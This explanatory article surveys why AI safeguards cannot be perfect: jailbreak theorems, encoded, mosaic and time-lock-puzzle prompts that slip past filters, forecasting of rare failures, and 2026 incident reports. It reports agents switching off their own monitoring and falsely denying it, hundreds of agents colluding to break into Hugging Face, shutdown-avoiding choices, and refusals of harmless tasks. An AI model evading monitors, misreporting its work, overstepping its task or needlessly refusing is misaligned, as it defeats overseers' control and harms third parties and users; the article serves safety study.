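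As a demonstration, the researchers found input embeddings that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data. But a chatbot's user types tokens, and the tokens in a vocabulary correspond to only a finite number of embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorem does not directly cover typed prompts. They also prove that when a model of this kind uses its first output as input to compute a second, there are certain pairs of outputs that no initial input can produce.

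The claim that some typed prompt can elicit any given output is not literally true of every model. A model that always picks the most likely token gives one answer per prompt. If it accepts 10 tokens and writes 20, there are far fewer possible prompts than possible answers, so most answers have no prompt that produces them.

Experiments show that short prompts can nevertheless strongly influence which single token a model produces next. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and used search programs to find a few tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely to follow it. On three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of up to 10 tokens worked at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the text, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75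 tokens the model already considered most likely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with only four added tokens. A developer therefore cannot rule out a token just because it was very unlikely before the user wrote anything.

Making a model produce an exact text is seldom much use to an attacker. A user might get a model to print almost anything by asking it to repeat the words, but would have to know the words already. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the risk is therefore moderate for text but more serious for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage. With text, an attacker generally wants a kind of answer whose details they do not know. Many jailbreaks get one indirectly by making the model begin with a phrase of agreement, which makes a harmful continuation much more likely.

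### Good and bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about kinds of behaviour instead of exact texts. They assume that every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for a given behaviour, such as politeness. They then describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

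P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before anyone has written a prompt, and refusal training makes it small. One can picture the components as the text the model would produce if it had learned only from rude sources or only from polite ones.

A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved component is more likely than the other to produce the sentences in the prompt, those sentences are evidence that the text comes from the ill-behaved component, and the model's next sentence will lean that way. In terms of odds:

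odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds of the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 999. If each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under that component, each sentence doubles the odds.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
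| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |

Ten sentences bring the weight to about one half. If training had made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024.

The theorem generalises this calculation. Let γ be a negative number such that the ill-behaved component's average score is never above γ, whatever the prompt. Let β measure how strongly each sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component favours it over the other, as an average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than this many sentences:

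(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In the example, β is log 2, or about 0.69. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 15 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common safeguards. A fixed opening instruction to behave well adds to the required prompt length in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the provider generates n answers and shows only the best-scoring one, the required length rises by (log n)/β. In the doubling example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers requires about 1,000 times as much computing from the provider and about ten more sentences from the attacker.

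Besides a positive α, the theorem requires that the ill-behaved component remain bad after every prompt and that each new sentence keep adding evidence in its favour. A positive probability for every token does not guarantee either condition. Refusal training could undermine the second, because its examples include harmful requests followed by polite refusals. A well-behaved component that has learned from these examples also predicts that users will write harmful things, so a harmful request is weaker evidence against it. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, and only to the model without a separate filter.

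To test the theory, the researchers used Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model from 2023. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original. For the two behaviours tested, they estimated that the component's starting weight was between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. About three sentences were still enough to turn the model against "agreeableness", and an opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. These results are good evidence that a short prompt can overturn a trained attitude in a 2023 model, but weaker evidence about dangerous technical instructions, because the experiments dealt with personality and political opinion.

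### Why the text alone cannot settle what is harmful

A separate filter can catch every dangerous input only if some recognisable class contains them all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that no such class exists, which deal with programs, codes and combinations of answers.

The argument about programs uses Rice's theorem (1953). Suppose a filter could determine whether any given program would ever delete the user's files. Someone could then write a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. To classify this program correctly, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every calculation. A model that writes code can write such programs, so no filter can judge all of them correctly by what they do.

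Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they cite the difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem remains hard on real computers.

Their argument about codes applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to answer in a code that only the user can read. If a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, a filter that checks only the output has to account for every code the user might know. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible code turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. A filter without access to the user's code must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

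This shows that harmfulness depends partly on what the reader can do with a text. But in practice, a user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the prompt may detect those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result does not cover filters that read both sides of the conversation. The model must also apply the code accurately, which was hard in 2023 but is much easier for a model that can run programs.

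The third argument concerns *mosaic prompts*, with which a user obtains permitted pieces from the model and combines them outside it. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. Many of its functions are harmless by themselves, and a user could request each one in a separate conversation. A filter might classify every answer correctly and still not prevent the user from building ransomware.

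A user can extract a forbidden text even from a model that says only "yes" or "no", by asking about the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 questions, and the model has to answer every one about the same text without a mistake.

Someone who uses mosaic prompts to get a program also has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who builds a text out of single letters already knows the text and gains nothing from the model. Mosaic prompts are most dangerous when the pieces are hard to make but easy to assemble.

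### What an exact filter would require

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and assume that the model can produce every finite text. They show that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right verdict in finite time. For example, a list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a certain action is not. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

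A real model has a maximum output length, so the number of possible texts is finite. In principle, an exact filter then exists as an enormous table with the right verdict for each text. The claim that no filter could ever separate the dangerous texts from the others is therefore literally false for a fixed policy and a limited length. This does not conflict with the argument about codes, because a fixed set of forbidden texts ignores what a particular reader can decode. However, the table's existence in principle does not give an engineer a way to build it.

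The same analysis supports putting controls on an agent's tools. If a policy names the actions it forbids, and a monitor can see and stop every action, the monitor can enforce the policy exactly. For the mail assistant, a monitor could enforce "never send mail to an address outside the company" this way, but not "never send a misleading message", because it would have to judge what the message means.

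### Filters that are faster than the model

Providers generally want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference can be enough to defeat a filter. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take anyone else at least a set amount of work to solve.

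In the version they use, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two primes. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. The successive results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Nobody has found a fast way to recover very large primes from n on an ordinary computer. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the squaring.

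An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker has another language model write an innocent-looking prompt, but uses these bits in place of the random draws that normally select each token.
3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to recover the bits.
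4. The target model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The prompt looks like any other prompt from the same source because the bits used to generate it look random. A filter would have to solve the puzzle to detect the attack, and that takes longer than the filter can run. Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a target model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. A filter could still stop the attack by rejecting every prompt, but then nobody could use the model.

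The theorem proves only that such a target model can exist. Ordinary chatbots do not search prompts for hidden random bits and solve puzzles they find there. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

Some real jailbreaks resemble the construction in that the model can decode something the filter cannot. In one case, attackers drew forbidden words as pictures made of keyboard symbols and told the model how to read them. But a page of symbols looks odd, so a cautious filter could block it without understanding it. The prompts in the proof look completely ordinary, so they are harder to stop than these jailbreaks.

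The theorem about prompts also does not rule out checking the answer, because the target model in the construction answers the decrypted request in plain text, and an output filter might recognise that the answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem under which even an output filter that runs for longer than the model can fail. That theorem assumes the harm itself is hidden behind a time-lock puzzle, which would take an impractical amount of time to solve without the secret primes. This assumption fits bomb instructions poorly, because they are useful to an attacker only if they are readable. It fits better when harm is hard for anyone to foresee, as in the paper's example of a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers.

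All these results are about filters without access to the model's internal computations. They do not rule out safeguards that use those computations, or a model that judges requests well by itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from external filters alone.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

In December 2025, Apostol Vassilev of NIST argued more sweepingly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through. The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

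The proof considers statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true of some prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and print the x it was about. The search program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program would be far shorter than n. It would still print x, which contradicts the proven statement. So for large n, the checker can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

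This establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about program length. The conclusion about guardrails does not follow, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would stop x without proving anything. The search program also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which it could do only if some procedure had already identified them. Vassilev offers a second version for prompts of limited length, but its unprovable statement is also about program length.

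Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language make a better case. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Even without a theorem, we can see that a filter will sometimes give the wrong answer if that sentence is its only input.

### From existence to cost

None of these proofs shows that an attack is easy or likely to succeed. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make mistakes in use, if those texts hardly ever come up. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. It passes only the permitted texts from a large enough finite collection of common texts. Finding out which texts to pass may still be impossible in practice.

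An average is less reassuring when someone is looking for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ share of uses by attackers × chance that an attack succeeds × smallest loss from a success

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary use. Even an imperfect safeguard could lower this minimum to one cent by cutting the success rate to 0.01%.

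Safeguards can make attacks harder and riskier. If there is a separate filter, an attacker needs wording that gets past it and still influences the model. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access and monitoring users, which makes repeated attempts risky. A provider may not be able to tell that one yes-or-no question is part of an attack, but 8,000 of them from one account are easier to notice. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt they do find may stop working if defenders follow Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

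Jiang and Haghtalab were less optimistic in 2025, taking the spread of jailbreaks as a sign that computing effort rarely stopped attackers. Finding the right input may be extremely hard in the worst case, but an attacker needs only a few successes. Vassilev likewise cites 2025 results in which prompt-based attacks on agents nearly always succeeded.

The 720 failed injection attempts in the 2026 Trajectory Labs test suggest that the effort required can rise greatly. If the attempts had been independent and equally difficult, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would need at least 240 attempts on average. This is only a rough guide, because the attempts shared 72 scenarios and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. It also applies only to text planted by a third party, not to users who jailbreak a model themselves.

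Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy based on meaning state the error rate it tolerates and the pattern of use and kind of attacker it assumes. A provider can test a promise such as "a skilled attacker with 100 attempts succeeds less than 1% of the time", and withdraw it when attackers improve. No finite number of tests could confirm that the model will never produce a forbidden answer.

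## How often does ordinary use go wrong with no attacker present?

Undesired outputs also occur when nobody is trying to elicit them. Someone asks a medical question and gets a dangerous answer, or a programmer gives an agent a routine job and the agent switches off an alarm while doing it. There is no single rate for all such failures, because the rate depends on the model, the task and what counts as a failure. Testers can measure how often one kind of failure occurs under fixed conditions. Using that measurement to estimate how often it occurs in daily use is much harder, and the most basic obstacle is scale.

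### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each request, whatever happened on the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in N requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

Suppose a failure occurs about once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it, so the developer will almost certainly miss it. In a billion requests, it should happen about 1,000 times. The developer would need about three million test prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once before release.

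A model can pass every prompt in a test and still fail many times in deployment. If it passes all 10,000 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

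### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The formula above gives every request the same chance of failure, but some prompts are far riskier than others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these differences in risk to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

A normal test runs each prompt once and records whether the answer was acceptable. The researchers instead estimated each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the share of answers that would show the undesired behaviour if the model answered the prompt many times. If a model refuses a harmful prompt 99 times out of 100 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 1%, and a single test would usually miss the behaviour. Sampling answers repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.

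They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as record floods, suggests that for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) should rise in a straight line with log n. They fitted that line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extended it to larger n.

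In a hypothetical example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent goes from −6 to −4. If the trend is a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts again multiplies the exponent by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Expected risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
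| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

No prompt in the test of 1,000 looked alarming, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that fails about once in 60 tries.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In another set of tests, which included samples as small as 100 prompts, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

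Those prompts all asked for harmful information, but a second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model choices between two options, one of which meant, for instance, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Nobody was trying to provoke the bad choice, yet the assistant's assigned role could make it more likely. In cases where no system prompt in the sample made the bad choice the more likely one, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The researchers point out that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

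The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require generating about that many. They expect the line to continue, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends it by six orders of magnitude, and an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. The forecasts also rest on ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate.

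The test prompts must also come from the same source as the real ones, and testers must name the undesired behaviour before they can measure its probability. These two conditions matter more for the rest of this section.

### Right once and right every time

Like other undesired outputs, wrong answers concentrate on particular wordings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, clause order or picture layout, but have the same task and difficulty.

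The Google researchers ran each question six times and calculated two scores from the results. The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the usual measure but averaged 85.8% on the stricter one.

Some drop is inevitable because 16 tries give more chances to fail than one. The last column below shows what the stricter score would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

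| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if every try were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

All five models did much better than the figures in the last column, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Usually only one question in a family caused trouble, often the same one for models from different companies. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total.

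A small, innocent change in a user's wording can turn a task the model always does correctly into one it usually gets wrong, so testing one phrasing doesn't establish that another will work.

About 3% of the failures were refusals, all by Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although every task was harmless. Such a refusal is an undesired output by the user's standard, and a safeguard caused it.

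The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong. The set therefore overrepresents weak spots, and these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. People working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. The benchmark is better evidence of how large the gap is between succeeding once and succeeding consistently, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

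The gap matters more when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it completes 200 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time.

### Harmless changes that weaken safeguards

Anyone who forecasts from test prompts also assumes that people will use the model the developer tested. But companies often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past replies to customers. By 2023 they could do this with Meta's openly released Llama models and, through a paid service, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

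*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the company doing it meant no harm. Common, benign datasets had this effect, though a smaller one than harmful examples. Refusal is a learned tendency, so it depends on the same weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and a dataset of ordinary replies to customers may contain nothing that would preserve it.

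The models in that experiment are several generations old, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest. But the result still means a safety test of the original model does not cover a customised copy. Later experience suggests that further training can help as well as harm. In July 2026 OpenAI described models that became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs. A model the company trained specifically to remember them stayed within its limits for longer.

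Long conversations can weaken safeguards without any retraining. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. The model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that went against its safeguards. The user in this example is in distress and is not trying to bypass the safeguards.

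Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable throughout. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, a conversation of 200 replies has about a 2% chance of containing at least one bad reply. OpenAI was describing a worse problem, in which the chance per reply rises as the conversation goes on. The mixture calculation by Wolf and colleagues suggests one way this could happen, since it applies whether or not the user intends to shift the model's behaviour.

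OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem existed, since a company has little reason to invent a defect in its own product, but it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurred or what caused it. The length of the conversation may be the cause, but people who talk to a chatbot for hours may also raise harder subjects than people who ask one question. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to send the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of a long, harmless one, and repeat the comparison many times.

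OpenAI later reported large improvements. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the share of acceptable responses in OpenAI's tests rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, and the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. If the remaining few percent are failures, that rate is high for conversations about suicide. But because the tests were built from difficult conversations, they can't show how often the model fails across all conversations, most of which don't involve suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced further changes to help the model notice danger that develops gradually.

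### Agents that went beyond their instructions

When an agent fails, the unwanted output is an action. Two incidents in October 2026 happened during routine programming work at OpenAI. In the first, on October 3, an agent was repairing a testing system. A user had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat app's history. The agent treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the company's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

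OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent was moving a program to a new setup, using an existing project as a template. It removed the program's monitoring to match that project, then told the user it had not done so.

In both cases, the agent considered whether to keep the monitoring and decided that its instructions allowed the change. Each instruction was harmless under its obvious reading, so a filter looking for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag.

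OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior, but suggested it might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish a job. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. Over-persistence alone does not easily explain the false denial, though a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

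In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills by asking each one to break into a practice target through one specified flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

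Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could reach other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

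The incident happened during a hacking test, which is not ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safety classifiers that check for hacking. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. Still, no outsider was directing the agents, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. The incident is strong evidence that agents can seriously harm a third party without an attacker, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often agents in normal jobs would do so.

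It also undermines the arithmetic at the start of this section, which assumes that each failure is independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a few percent of the total. Most of them joined something that other agents had started, so that percentage is not the chance that an agent working alone would go wrong. More than 50 agents found the main message board within hours of its first message. When failures spread like this, a company could see none for months and then hundreds in one weekend, which it could not predict from an average rate.

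A forecast would also be little help with behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. In the July 2026 post on long runs, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that pre-release tests had missed. The company noticed because it had limited the model to monitored internal use. It paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so testing has to continue after release, with a way to stop the model.

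### What the published incidents can count

The incidents that companies disclose are an uncertain basis for estimating a failure rate. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data.

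The number of published incidents depends on how many happened, what share the company noticed and what share of those it made public. If a company notices half of its incidents and publishes half of the ones it notices, ten published incidents mean that forty happened. Outsiders don't know either share. If the count rises after a company introduces a new reporting process, that may only mean employees are reporting more.

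Companies appear to miss some incidents, or find them late. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

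Outside investigators can check a company's account, but they depend on the company for access. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text.

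Even with full access, the team could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those AI analysts made mistakes, some of which the team did not catch for some time. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates, though the team could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them.

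OpenAI's disclosures also don't show that its agents are worse than its competitors'. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. If every company logged incidents by the same rules, their counts would be comparable. To calculate rates, companies would also have to publish how many similar tasks their agents completed without an incident.

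Users' reactions give providers another source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which a reasoning model uses people's responses to the assistant to work out whether it did something wrong. Because the method starts from real conversations, it can find kinds of failure that no tester listed beforehand. It works best when the user notices the problem, but the programmer whose agent falsely said it had left the monitoring in place would have had no reason to complain.

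## What makes a use of an AI system adversarial?

To count failures that happen without an attacker, a tester must be able to tell whether an attacker was present. On a file server, the tester can usually tell from access rights. Chatbot users all have permission to type what they like, so the tester needs a different way to decide whether a use is *adversarial*.

People commonly use six criteria to judge whether a use is adversarial: the user's intent, the user's awareness of breaking a rule, an unusual form of input, a lack of authorisation, a harmful result, and a breach of the provider's policy. Intent comes closest to what most people mean by "adversarial", but nobody can observe it directly. The other five are often easier to check, and people use them as evidence of intent or in place of it.

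### Two kinds of intent

Suppose a nurse and a poisoner each ask a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together. They type the same words and get the same answer. The poisoner's use is adversarial and the nurse's is not, only because their intent differs.

A person can intend to cause harm without intending to defeat a safeguard, or intend to defeat a safeguard without intending harm. Suppose a curious teenager copies a jailbreak from a forum and uses it to get a model to answer a question about explosives. The teenager meant no harm, so this is ordinary use under a test based on intent to harm. Yet the teenager deliberately defeated a safeguard, and the people who maintain it would want to know. Under a test based on intent to defeat a safeguard, the teenager's use is adversarial, but a fraudster who simply asks for a convincing letter and gets one is an ordinary user.

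| | Tries to get past a safeguard | Does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Means to harm someone | Thief with a jailbreak | Fraudster who asks politely |
| Means no harm | Curious teenager, hired tester | Nurse, novelist |

A police officer would worry more about the fraudster, but an engineer would worry more about the teenager, because the teenager's jailbreak will work just as well for others who copy it.

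In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) divide AI risk by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, a chatbot has a safety problem if gaps in its training data lead it to give wrong medical advice, and a security problem if an attacker gets past its filters and makes it write malicious code. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk.

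The paper illustrates the split with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum for it. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a key that only Alice and Bob have.

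The illustration is a good argument for planning separately for accidents and attacks, but it is less helpful for deciding which has just happened. Bob doesn't need to decide, because a message authentication code detects a garbled message whether noise or Eve garbled it. Chatbots have no equivalent, since honest users have no secret key that marks their questions as honest.

Lin and colleagues' own summary for chatbots has this difficulty. It lists avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety and resisting jailbreaks under security. If a model explains how to make a poison, a developer cannot classify the failure as either one without knowing how and why the user got the answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap.

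### What users know

If a use is adversarial when the user knows they are breaking a rule, then a teenager who copies a jailbreak is correctly counted as adversarial, because anyone who copies one knows there is a restriction to get around. This test also correctly excludes a user in distress who unintentionally weakens ChatGPT's safeguards over a long conversation.

The test fails for a fraudster who has never read a usage policy and assumes that a chatbot will write anything. This person knows that fraud is illegal but not that the provider forbids it, so the result depends on which rule the test refers to.

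If the model explains why it won't help, a user who then rewords the request knows which of the provider's rules they are trying to get past. But a novelist whose harmless scene sets off a filter will probably reword it too.

### What the input looks like

A filter can detect an odd-looking input without guessing the user's intent. A forbidden word drawn in keyboard symbols, for example, is good evidence of an attack. But a novelist's request for a scene in which a poisoner instructs an apprentice has the same form as a common jailbreak, and a fraudster's request for a letter can look like ordinary office work. Even a plain request to fix some code led to a dispute over whether someone had jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5.

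Researchers in image recognition had a similar argument years earlier. Many studied *adversarial examples* in the form of photographs with small pixel changes, often too small for a person to notice, that made a program mislabel the picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objected that this had little to do with how real attackers behave. The paper adopted a definition from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Under this definition, whether an input is adversarial depends partly on who supplied it, and the input need not look unusual.

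They then asked what real attackers are free to do, and sorted the possibilities by how much the situation restricts them. The last column of the table below adds comparable cases for language models.

| What the attacker can supply | Example from the paper | Comparable case with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | No convincing example found | No obvious case |
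| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection | A banned text, reworded to evade a moderation filter |
| Anything that would not make a person suspicious | A sound that triggers a voice assistant while its owner is listening | A command in an email that the user will also read |
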